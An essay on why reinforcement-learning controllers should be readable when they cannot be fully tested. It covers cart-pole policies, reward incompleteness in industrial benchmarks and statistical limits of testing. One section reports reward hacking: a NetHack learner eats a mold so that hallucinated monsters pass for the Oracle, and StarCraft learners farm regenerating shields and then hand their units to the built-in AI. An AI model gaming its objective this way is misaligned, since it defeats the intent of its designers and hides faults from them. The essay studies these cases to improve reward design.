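# Why the policies learned by reinforcement learning should be understandable when they cannot be fully tested

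## Learned controllers and what it means to understand one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for what follows. Engineers use it to produce controllers, which are rules that set how far to open a valve or how hard to push a cart based on the machine's current state. Such a rule is more generally called a policy. A person specifies how to score the results, and an algorithm searches for a policy that scores well, so nobody writes the policy by hand.

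The search usually returns a neural network, a long formula with anywhere from hundreds to billions of fitted numbers. The network may control the machine very well, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from the numbers about what it will do in a new situation. Some researchers therefore argue that learned policies for machines such as turbines and vehicles should take a form that people can read.

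### Balancing a pole on a cart

Cart-pole balancing is a standard practice problem in the field. A cart runs along a straight track with a pole hinged to its top, and the controller must push the cart back and forth to keep the pole from falling, much as a person balances a broom on an open palm. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) compares eight ways of producing a controller for this problem.

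Four numbers describe the situation at any moment: the angle of the pole, the speed at which that angle is changing, the position of the cart, and the speed of the cart. Together they make up the state. Every 0.025 seconds the policy takes in the state and puts out an action, in this case a force on the cart between −10 and +10 newtons. The cart and pole move a little, which gives a new state, and the learner receives a reward that depends on it:

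- 0 if the pole leans less than 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) and the cart is within 0.5 of the middle of the track;
- −1 if the pole leans more than 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) or the cart is more than 2.4 from the middle, which counts as failure;
- −0.1 in every other case.

No reward is positive, so the best total a policy can get is zero. After a failure, the system stays stuck and loses a full point at every remaining step.

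A Markov decision process is a problem with a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that would help predict what comes next. The four cart-pole numbers meet that condition in simulation. They did not meet it when Hein and colleagues built a real cart with cheap sensors, because the readings were noisy and the speeds had to be calculated from differences between positions. The learning algorithm then had 50 inputs to choose from, covering the last ten time steps.

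The learner's aim is not the next reward but the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later ones counted for less. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The Siemens group set it to 0.97 and stopped the sum after 100 steps, or two and a half seconds, by which time a reward counts for about a twentieth of its face value. A little arithmetic gives a feel for the scale. A policy that fails at once gets a return of about −32. One that keeps the pole up throughout but never reaches the region where the reward is 0 gets about −3.2. The grade of a policy is its average return over many starting states, and learning is the search for a policy with the best grade.

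### Three policies for one job

*Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017), an earlier paper from the same group, used a neural network policy with two layers of ten neurons as its baseline. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fitted weights, adds them up and maps the sum into a fixed range. The first layer feeds the second, and the second layer's outputs give the force. The network is tiny by modern standards, and its roughly 170 fitted numbers would fit on one page. But no single number means much, because the effect of any weight depends on all the others.

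Compare an equation that a learning algorithm found for Hein and colleagues in 2020:

push = 6.98 × (pole angle) + 2 × (angular speed of pole) + (cart position) + 0.94 × (cart speed)

Anyone with a calculator can work out what this policy does in a given state, and it is also possible to reason about its behaviour in general. The lean of the pole has the largest weight, and if the pole tips to the right, the policy pushes the cart to the right. When the cart is to the right of the middle, the position term adds a push further to the right, even though the cart needs to return. This is because the pole first has to lean towards the middle, and briefly driving the cart outwards tips it that way. Setting the sum to zero gives the balance point. With the cart 0.5 to the right and nothing moving, the push is zero when the pole leans about 4 degrees to the left.

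A control engineer would also recognise the equation, because the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook design method, produced one of the same form and with the same signs for the same task. The two equations weigh the pole's angle against its angular speed in similar ratios (3.5 and 3.8). The short form did not worsen performance here. The equation's average penalty (the return with its sign flipped) was 2.73, against 2.83 for neural network policies trained on the same data.

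In their 2017 paper, Hein and colleagues measured the difference in form by counting the parts of each formula, with one point for each variable, constant, addition or multiplication and four for each squashing function. The four-term equation scores 13 and the network 2,471. The network's score exaggerates the gap somewhat, because writing the network as a single formula repeats the whole first layer inside every neuron of the second.

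A decision tree is another kind of readable policy. It consists of yes-or-no questions about the state, and each path through them ends in a leaf that specifies an action. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained a tree with only four leaves. They used a slightly different task from the Siemens one, *Cart Pole* from Gymnasium, a widely used library of practice problems. In this version, the controller can only push left or right with a fixed force, and it earns one point for every step, up to 500, that the pole stays up and the cart stays within bounds. Because of these differences, we can compare the policies for the two versions but not their scores.

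If the pole leans left and is turning left, the tree pushes left. If it leans right and is turning right, the tree pushes right. If lean and turn disagree, the tree pushes towards the side the pole is on. Taken literally, these rules amount to "push towards the lean", which would need only two leaves, not four. The other two presumably matter because of the exact thresholds, which a plain-language summary like this one leaves out.

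The tree also never tests the cart's position, according to Vos and Verwer's account of its four paths. This is tolerable on the Gymnasium task, where being off centre carries no penalty until the cart goes out of bounds. The Siemens reward, however, deducts a tenth of a point per step for being off centre. An engineer considering moving the tree from the Gymnasium task to the Siemens one could predict trouble by reading it, without running it.

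Decision trees grow larger than necessary unless someone limits their size. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trained trees to copy the actions of neural network policies and allowed up to 1,024 leaves. Even for cart-pole, the tree grew far larger than the task required. They then pruned branches, re-running the policy after each cut to check whether its return had dropped. The last cut reduced the cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance.

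### Learning from records

In its basic form, reinforcement learning is trial and error on the system itself. The learner starts with an arbitrary policy and improves it using the results of its actions. This is called online learning, and it does no harm in a simulator. On a power plant, it would put real equipment under a controller that has not yet learned to run it. Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2016), in *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compare this to pilot training, which uses flight simulators because the consequences of a bad policy in a real aircraft are too severe.

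Time is an obstacle as well as danger. Steffen Udluft, a co-author of the 2017 equation paper, also worked on a learned controller for gas turbines. In a 2017 Siemens inventors' profile, he explains that with the amounts of data then usual in reinforcement learning, a turbine would have had to run for about 100 years to show the program every operating situation. The team developed a method that needs much less data and works on recorded data. In Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*, Siemens Energy executive Mirko Düsel reports that five turbines in Dubai run with the resulting controller and that nitrogen oxide emissions fell by as much as 10%, which is the vendor's own figure. According to Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner*, the policy in that product is a neural network, so Siemens has deployed an opaque policy even though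 its researchers argue for readable ones.

Learning from a fixed set of records is called offline or batch learning. Plants already log their operation, and each entry the learner needs has four parts: a state, the action taken, the next state and the reward. In the cart-pole comparison, all eight methods used the same 10,000 entries. For the hardware cart, a person produced about 17,000 entries by driving it with a game pad.

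The Siemens methods for readable policies first use such records to fit a model that predicts how each state variable will change, given the present state and action. They then test candidate policies on this model from many starting points, add up the predicted rewards, and keep the candidates with the highest totals. No candidate runs on the real machine during this search. The model can be an unreadable neural network, even though the resulting policy is a four-term equation.

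Records, however, cover only what somebody has already done. A new policy may steer the system into states, or choose actions, that hardly occur in the data. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes this problem, which is usually called distribution shift. The learner then has to extrapolate, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the central danger of the offline approach. In the cart-pole comparison, one of the eight methods had no fixed policy and instead searched the learned model at every step for the best sequence of forces. It had the lowest penalty of the eight on the model, 1.25, but its penalty on the benchmark itself was 4.20. That was worse than the equation, whose penalty rose from 2.00 on the model to 2.73 on the benchmark. This is probably because a thorough search finds the places where the model underestimates the penalty.

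Whoever approves a policy learned from records has to judge it before it has run on the real system. The policy has a good score on a model, but it lacks the operating history that a policy learned online would have. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points to the high cost of deploying untested policies in the process industries and recommends using existing plant data to assess them beforehand.

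### Readable policies and explanations added afterwards

The equation has interpretability, which the network lacks. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". They attribute the need for it to incomplete statements of the problem, and add that there is little consensus on what the word means or how to test for it. Their deliberately broad definition covers both an equation that an engineer reads directly and a separate program that produces explanations of a network.

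*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes interpretability from explainability. It treats interpretability as a passive quality of the model, meaning that the policy has a form a person can read. Explainability is active and external, usually a method that somebody applies to an opaque policy after training to clarify or justify its decisions. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. A typical one is a heat map that marks which parts of the input mattered most for a decision.

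The distinction matters because a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the policy. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) lists this lack of faithfulness among the main problems of post-hoc explanation, and adds that a heat map can show that an input was important without showing why. The equation cannot be unfaithful to the policy, because it is the policy that runs.

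Readable copies of an opaque policy, such as the trees that Ringer and Tokic start from, are a borderline case. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups them with policies learned directly in a readable form. Someone approving a controller needs to know whether the tree or the original network will run the machine. If the tree replaces the network, reading the tree is reading the controller. Otherwise the tree is only a post-hoc explanation, and it may be wrong in just the unusual state that the engineer was worried about.

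A policy in a readable form may still be too hard for anyone to follow. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses the word "simulatability" for a stricter requirement, that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and the model's parameters to the output in reasonable time. By that standard, a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so researchers should measure whether people can follow a particular policy rather than assume they can.

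Hein and colleagues argue for readable controllers because complex industrial tasks can almost never be tested completely. They openly claim that a class of policies is interpretable and then look for the best policy in that class. Both the argument and the claim need checking. It is unclear whether being able to read a controller helps when nobody can test every case, or how anyone would know. The four-leaf tree is mildly encouraging, since reading it revealed that a question about the cart was missing. But cart-pole has only four state variables, and anyone who reads that tree already knows what a good solution looks like.

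## Identifying what the reward and the tests leave out

When Hein and colleagues make the case for readable controllers in industry, they take their argument from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who were writing about machine learning in general. Applied to a controller, it goes roughly like this:

1. People want more from a controller than a high return. They want it to be safe, for example, and to treat the people it affects fairly.
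2. Nobody can write some of these criteria down completely, whether as a number or as a list of tests.
3. A learning algorithm can optimise only what somebody has written down, and a test can check only what somebody has written down. A high return and a full set of passed tests therefore leave open whether the controller meets the other criteria.
4. A person who can follow the controller's reasoning can still check it against those criteria, because people often recognise a bad reason that they could not have listed in advance.
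5. So where the unwritten criteria matter, people should be able to follow the controller's reasoning.

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not number their steps or state the "because" in step 4, but the argument needs it or something like it. Steps 1 to 3 seem hard to dispute for any real plant. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which is a claim about what people can do.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

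Doshi-Velez and Kim call the gap in steps 2 and 3 incompleteness, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Engineers who are uncertain of a missile's position can calculate how far off their estimate is likely to be and plan for that, but incompleteness produces an error of unknown size.

*A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) describes the industrial benchmark, a simulated plant designed to be about as hard to control as a gas or wind turbine, without copying any particular machine. At every step the plant reports its consumption of fuel or other resources, with some random error. The typical error is 1 unit plus 2% of the true value, or about 3 for a true consumption of 100. More data reduces this uncertainty. If the errors are independent, averaging a hundred readings lowers the typical error to about 0.3.

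Suppose that one of the plant's moving parts wears out faster when the controller moves it often, and the reward leaves this out. A million more consumption readings would only make the estimate of consumption more precise. Nobody can put an error bar on the wear until somebody notices that it is missing from the reward. The team can then measure the wear and add it, which leaves an ordinary estimation problem. How incomplete the reward is therefore depends partly on what the team has thought of so far.

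### Five kinds of incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which a problem statement is incomplete. Most of their examples come from medicine, lending and cars, but each situation also arises with controllers.

Scientific understanding is one thing the reward leaves out, because nobody knows how to write a reward for it. In the mountain car problem, another standard exercise, a car with a weak engine has to reach the top of a hill, and it must first roll backwards to gather momentum. The learner loses a point for every step until the car arrives. Hein and colleagues searched for short equations to use as policies and found one with a single term, which pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. This policy gets the car to the top more slowly than longer equations do, so it earns a lower reward. But a person who wants to know how the problem works probably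 learns more from it than from any of the others.

Nobody can list every scenario in which a controller might fail, so tests of its safety are incomplete. Hein and colleagues used the last 30 readings of six quantities, 180 numbers in all, to describe the current condition of the industrial benchmark well enough to predict what it will do next. No list of test cases comes close to covering all the combinations of these numbers.

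Ethical criteria can be too abstract to write down in full. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses a reward that adds up how many degrees each of eight zones lies outside the range from 20 to 26°C. One zone at 34°C therefore counts the same as all eight at 27°C. The people in the hot zone would consider the first case worse, but it is not obvious what formula for fairness they and their neighbours would accept.

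The same reward also has a mismatched objective, meaning that the learner optimises a stand-in for the real goal. Comfort depends on humidity and air movement as well as temperature, and a standard comfort index covers all three. The test building lacked the sensors needed to calculate that index, so the reward measures comfort by temperature alone, and a muggy room at 25°C scores as fully comfortable.

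The last kind concerns trade-offs between objectives that somebody has written down. In *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data*, Weber, Swazinna and colleagues (2023) give the example of a gas turbine operator who wants maximum power when demand is high and otherwise prefers to save fuel, reduce wear on the components or cut emissions. They also show how much a weight in the reward can matter, using a controller that must move a cart to a new position while balancing a pole on it. With a weight of 3 on the pole's angle, the controller kept the pole nearly upright throughout. With a weight of 1, it let the pole fall and swing through, because that got the cart there faster. Each policy was good by its own reward, but the swing would have surprised an engineer who chose a weight of 1 without considering such moves.

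### What a weight of 3 decides

The industrial benchmark is a good place to see this in numbers, because its designers published every equation. The controller adjusts three settings, called velocity, gain and shift, each between 0 and 100. A fourth quantity, the setpoint, comes from outside, like the load that customers demand from a power plant. The plant reports its consumption and its fatigue, meaning wear, and the reward at each step is

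reward = −consumption − 3 × fatigue

Leaving aside delays, random error and the effect of shift, consumption is

exp((2 × setpoint + 4 × velocity + 2.5 × gain) / 100)

and fatigue is

F × (30,000 / (5 × velocity + 100) − 0.01 × gain²)

with a minimum of zero. F is a partly random factor between one-third and one. It also depends on the settings, but for a rough comparison we can hold it at two-thirds. Raising the velocity then increases consumption and reduces fatigue. With the setpoint at 70 and the gain at 50, two choices of velocity compare as follows:

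| Velocity | Consumption | Fatigue | Penalty with weight 3 | Penalty with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 104.6 | 40.5 | 226.0 | 145.1 |
| 20 | 31.5 | 83.3 | 281.5 | 114.8 |

The faster setting is clearly better with a weight of 3 on wear, but the slower one is better with a weight of 1, even though it wears the plant out twice as fast. The preference flips at a weight of about 1.7. Choosing 3 means judging that one unit of wear is worth three units of fuel. The plant's behaviour doesn't determine that judgement, which in a real plant would depend on the prices of fuel and spare parts and the date of the next overhaul.

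The formula also leaves out much of what a plant manager might complain about. It adds up consumption step by step, so a plant that uses a steady 100 units scores about the same as one that swings between 50 and 150. It has no term for the sound the plant makes or how often an operator has to check on it. More surprisingly, the reward doesn't depend on whether the plant delivers the load. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the benchmark as a different problem from the one in the original formula: bringing the velocity to the setpoint, say from 50 to 70, while keeping both costs low.

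The best-documented omission concerns shift. Hein and colleagues designed the plant so that the best policy has to keep moving shift back and forth in a certain rhythm, and doing so well can lower consumption by up to 25 units. Fatigue depends on the setpoint, velocity and gain but not on shift, so the original reward does not penalize this movement, although on a real machine it would wear something out. Six years later Weber and colleagues, from the same company, added a penalty based on how much shift had varied over the last ten steps. When they increased its weight, the learned policy moved shift less, and they report no harm to the other performance measure.

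Hein and colleagues seem to have been aware that a reward can be fully known and still be incomplete. They write in the benchmark paper that the reward was always known explicitly in the industrial tasks behind their design, but that people sometimes had to adjust it before it expressed the goal properly.

Weber and colleagues mainly propose a policy that takes the weights as inputs, so that an operator can raise or lower a weight, such as the 3, while the plant runs. This helps with trade-offs between terms already in the formula, but it cannot add a term that is missing from it. Their policies were neural networks, so adding the missing term for shift did not require a readable policy.

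### Rewards that learners have exploited

Learning algorithms search hard for high returns, so they can find gaps in a reward that might otherwise have done no harm. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when a learner gets a high return in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a reward is formally defined as hackable if optimising it can lower the return measured by the true objective, and most practical rewards are hackable to some degree.

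*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, many directly from the researchers involved. One comes from NetHack, a computer game in which the player explores a dungeon. In 2024 a team trained a learner to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Its recorded success rate was 40%, far above that of any earlier method. When the researchers looked at its behaviour, they found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which change the appearance of every monster on the screen at each step. Sooner or later a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the reward function, which checked only for the Oracle's symbol next to the player, recorded a success.

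Earlier learners had trained in the same environment without finding this trick. The researchers suspected that their learner found it by exploring better. If so, a reward that has caused no trouble with one learning algorithm may fail with a stronger one.

Closing a loophole may not be enough either. In a benchmark based on the game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded learners for damaging enemy units. Some of those units have shields that grow back, so the learners stopped finishing them off and let the shields recover so they could damage them again. After the designers fixed that, the learners found that they could leave the area the simulator controlled. This handed their units over to the game's built-in computer player, which was quite good at fighting.

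Robot controllers have similar problems. *SHOES* (2026) describes training a four-legged robot in two stages, first to walk and then to adapt to changed hardware. The reward for the first stage included terms for posture and gait. Keeping those terms in the second stage made the robot stand still or walk very cautiously, presumably because a robot that barely moves still earns reward for good posture. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) deliberately created a failure by giving a simulated walking robot a large bonus whenever it moved fast and hit the ground hard, imitating a faulty sensor. The learner that received the bonus did worse on the intended measure than one that did not.

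Designers can sometimes foresee an exploit. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) wrote a reward for a learned controller of cooling valves in hotels, and they gave no bonus for using less energy than the target. They explain that with such a bonus, a closed valve would earn reward while comfort collapsed. The comfort penalty stops growing once a room is 2°C off, and it has a weight of 0.4, so a hot room lowers the reward by at most 0.4 points per step. Any larger energy bonus would outweigh that penalty, so the controller would gain by keeping the valve shut. The reward still has this cap, so a room that is 2°C too warm and one that is 8°C too warm get the same comfort score.

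Most of these discoveries did not involve reading a policy. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes that people have mostly found such shortcuts by observing the system after training or deployment. The StarCraft team saw the return rising and thought all was well until they watched the battles. This is a problem for step 4, since watching seems to achieve what the argument relies on understanding to do. The best reply is probably that watching can be risky. A researcher can replay a game as often as necessary, but watching a bad policy on a power plant means letting it run the plant. Watching also covers only the situations that happen to come up.

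Watching a learner or reading its policy may not reveal the cause of a fault. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, a learner walks around a grid that contains pits. When the designers set the reward for falling into a pit to +20, the best policy was to walk straight into the nearest one, and the learner did so in all ten runs. With a reward of +5, the best policy still avoided the pits, but a learner with too little training walked into one anyway. The designers at first mistook this for reward hacking. An engineer who reads a policy that heads for the pit can tell that something is wrong, but not whether to fix the reward or train the learner for longer.

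### Whether reading exposes the gaps

Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt two kinds of systems from the need for explanation. The first is systems whose mistakes have no significant consequences, and the second is systems studied and validated so well in real use that people trust them despite their imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, the sorting of mail by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance can qualify only for the second reason, because a mistake there could kill hundreds of people.

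If a long record can take the place of an explanation, then being able to read a controller matters most while the controller is new. Controllers learned offline are always new when they come up for approval. An opaque controller could also become exempt from the need for an explanation as its record grows. Ali and colleagues are attempting something like this with their hotel valves. Their controller runs on 104 units in shadow mode, which means it recommends valve positions that nobody carries out. They conclude from a sixty-day replay of data that it is fit to take control, but that only a live trial can show whether it does better than the existing system. However, the controller is designed to retrain every night, so last month's record belongs to a slightly different policy.

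Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe explanation as only one way to make the effects of a gap visible. Besides monitoring, engineers can set fixed limits. In the hotels, no command can move a valve by more than 10 percentage points in one five-minute step, whatever the learned policy outputs. Such a limit works even if nobody understands the policy, but someone has to anticipate the need for it.

Reading a policy probably does sometimes help with a gap that nobody has thought of. An engineer who reads a rule that keeps swinging a control back and forth may well ask what that does to the machine, even if nobody had listed wear as a concern. Lipton retells a medical case in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so a test on past records would have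 confirmed it. But a doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk has an obvious reason to object before the hospital uses the model to decide whom to treat first.

The gap in the humidity example is harder to spot by reading the policy. A short rule that opens the cooling valve as the temperature rises looks sensible, and nothing in it would make a reader think of humidity. The same goes for the cart's position, which the four-leaf cart-pole tree never tests. So reading seems likely to help when a gap makes the policy do something strange, but much less when it makes the policy leave out a reasonable consideration. Step 4 is true of only some gaps, and Doshi-Velez and Kim offer no experiment that would show how many.

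### Lipton's doubts about the motives

Lipton asks whether people who demand interpretability know what they want it for. The motives in the literature are diverse and sometimes conflict. They include trust, the discovery of causes, performance under new conditions, useful information and fairness. Trust is the weakest of these in Lipton's account. If trust means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it, and interpretability adds nothing. If it means comfort, people may be more comfortable with a model they understand even when the understanding serves no purpose. Lipton also warns against giving up performance merely to satisfy institutions that are biased against new methods.

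This criticism applies to part of the Siemens case. In both of their papers on readable policies, Hein and colleagues say that experts are more likely to accept or deploy a controller they can understand. That may be true, and it matters to anyone who wants the controller used. But an engineer can accept a readable controller that has a serious fault, so acceptance is not evidence that reading it made anyone safer.

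The incompleteness argument holds up better against the criticism, and Lipton comes close to making it. Lipton says all the motives for interpretation involve a mismatch between the formal objective and the real consequences of using a model, and that interpretation serves goals people consider important but struggle to formalise. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who do not cite Lipton, answer the charge of vagueness by asking researchers to state how their problem is incomplete. Lipton also notes that reinforcement learning does not avoid the mismatch, since it too depends on a well-defined numerical objective.

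They differ more in their emphasis on the remedy. Lipton suggests that richer objectives could close some of the gap, and the added penalty on shift is a good example. It seems right to repair the reward wherever someone can say what is missing, and to rely on reading the controller only for the rest. An engineer who wants to argue for a readable controller should then be able to say, at least roughly, what the reward still leaves out.

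### Listing the gaps in a given problem

The cases above suggest a procedure for someone who has a reward in hand and a controller to approve:

1. Put each weight into words as a rate of exchange, such as "we would burn three more units of fuel to save one unit of wear", and ask the people who pay for the fuel and the repairs whether they agree.
2. Go through the controls one at a time and ask what it costs to move each of them. This would have caught the problem with shift. Then go through the people affected, including operators and neighbours, and ask what each would complain about.
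3. Look for the laziest way to score well. Calculate the return for doing nothing, for shutting the valve, and for repeating one profitable move for ever. If any of these beats a policy that does the job, change the reward before training.
4. Sort the results. If an item has a known error margin, treat it as a matter of measurement. If someone can write it as a term in the reward or as a fixed limit, do so. Keep a list of the rest, and record for each item which part of the problem is incomplete (the inputs, the constraints or the costs, for instance) and how serious it is, as Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend.
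5. Measure whatever the reward omits, if a sensor for it exists, and log it separately during training and trials. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same advice for all measures of real performance.
6. For each item still on the list, write down what a reader of the policy should look for. For wear, that might be a control that never comes to rest. If nobody can think of anything that would show up in the policy, reading it will probably not help with that item.
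7. Start again whenever the reward, the plant or the learning algorithm changes. Dharna and colleagues advise against trusting a new objective even after extensive experiments.

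## Estimating how much testing can show

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that safety calls for explanations, and they describe several obstacles to testing: nobody can list every scenario in which a system might fail, running it on every possible input may be infeasible, and people may not recognise every bad output. The last obstacle belongs with the criteria that no test encodes, while the others are about quantity. A sample of tests may still give enough confidence when nobody can test everything, just as pollsters can estimate the result of an election without asking every voter. The number of tests an engineer needs depends on how rare a failure has to be, and hardly at all on the number of possible inputs.

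### Counting the cases

Cart-pole has four state variables, so ten values for each give 10⁴, or 10,000, states. Starting the Siemens version once from each state and running it for two and a half seconds would take about seven hours in real time, and much less on a computer. But this grid is coarse, with neighbouring pole angles almost 9 degrees apart. With a hundred values per variable there are 100 million states, and the same test would take nearly eight years in real time.

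The industrial benchmark is far too large to test exhaustively. Even if each of the 180 numbers that Hein and colleagues use to describe its condition could take only two values, there would be 2¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁴, combinations. A computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 5 × 10³⁷ years.

That count is too high, because most of the combinations cannot occur. The velocity setting, for example, can change by at most a hundredth of its range per step. But even if we count only the histories in which each of the three controls moves up or down by its full amount at every step, there are more than 10²⁶, so we cannot test every case.

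One test can sometimes replace many. A bridge that carries 100 tonnes will carry 50, so nobody needs to test it with every lighter load. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that engineers cannot rely on this kind of continuity in software, which fails on specific and non-obvious combinations of events. Whether one test of a learned policy can replace many depends on the policy's form.

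### Why a policy is harder to test than a classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might sort photographs of turbine blades into cracked and sound. Its answer for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. An engineer can therefore collect and label test photographs once and use them for every new classifier.

A policy's actions affect which states it reaches next. Two cart-pole policies that start from the same position soon reach different ones because they push the cart differently. Because of this distribution shift, records from an old controller cannot serve as a test set for a new one. The engineer has to run whole episodes, from a starting state to an end point, and run them again whenever the policy changes.

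Single decisions are also hard to mark right or wrong. In the mountain car problem, driving away from the goal looks like a mistake but is necessary. In pole balancing, a slight overcorrection may be harmless once but bring the pole down if the policy repeats it forty times a second. Failure is usually easier to define for the whole episode, for instance as the pole falling.

In a simulator without randomness, a fixed policy produces exactly one sequence of states from each starting state. The engineer then only has to sample starting states and any disturbances, rather than every history the system could have.

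### Trials without a failure

Average return is fairly easy to measure. In the Siemens cart-pole task, every return lies between about −32 and 0, so 10,000 random episodes are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.3. But dropping the pole once in 10,000 episodes lowers a policy's average by at most 0.0032, so a policy that fails occasionally can have an average return indistinguishable from that of one that never fails.

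To rule out rare failures, an engineer has to count them directly. Suppose that a policy fails with probability p in each episode, and that the episodes are independent. The probability of n episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, we choose n so that this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in a million episodes, the engineer needs about 3 million independent episodes without a failure. For 99% confidence, the engineer needs about 4.6 million.

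The 95% means that if the policy failed in at least one in a million episodes, a run of this length would have no failures at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the policy is good enough.

Whether 3 million episodes is a lot depends on the system. A simulator that computes a million cart-pole steps per second would finish them in five minutes. A real cart would need 87 days, not counting the time to reset it. A plant where each episode takes an hour would need more than 340 years.

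The formula also assumes the best case, in which no episode fails. If one episode fails and the engineer leaves the policy unchanged, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million episodes in total, with no other failures. Usually the engineer will want to fix the fault, and then the earlier episodes are evidence only about the old policy. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time again.

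### Cars and aircraft

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmarks were the 2013 rates for American drivers: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

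| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate* | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

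*With an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

The first row uses the formula above, with miles instead of episodes. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. Demonstrating safety gets harder as the cars improve, because there are fewer failures to count.

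Ten years later, Waymo has almost covered the shortest of the distances for deaths. The company says its robotaxis had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths over that distance, with about a one-in-twenty chance of causing none. A fleet of this size has therefore driven only about far enough for zero deaths to count as evidence at the 95% level. Even then, the calculation assumes that one unchanged driving system drove all those miles.

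More frequent kinds of harm are much easier to measure. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

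Aviation has far stricter requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten.

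Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month in use and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the first failure appears after an average of only 16 days of testing. They expect few real-time systems to qualify, but some building controllers come closer than flight controls do. For a valve controller that acts every five minutes, their formula gives 380 years of testing at the aviation standard. If the building's owner can accept one failure in a million ten-hour periods, the figure falls to less than five months.

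Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem by asking what someone should expect after watching a system run for a time t₀ without failure, if that person knows nothing else about it. Under their model of complete ignorance, the probability that the system will survive for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one-in-eleven chance of lasting another 10,000. To expect an even chance of another billion hours without a failure, an observer must first see it run for a billion hours without one.

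### Tests that do not match the conditions of use

All these figures hold only if the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the controller will work. Ten thousand hours in one building during one mild summer are not ten thousand independent trials, and they would not reveal a fault that shows up only in frost. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for converting a program's reliability in one environment into a prediction for another. The robotaxi record has the same limit, because the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

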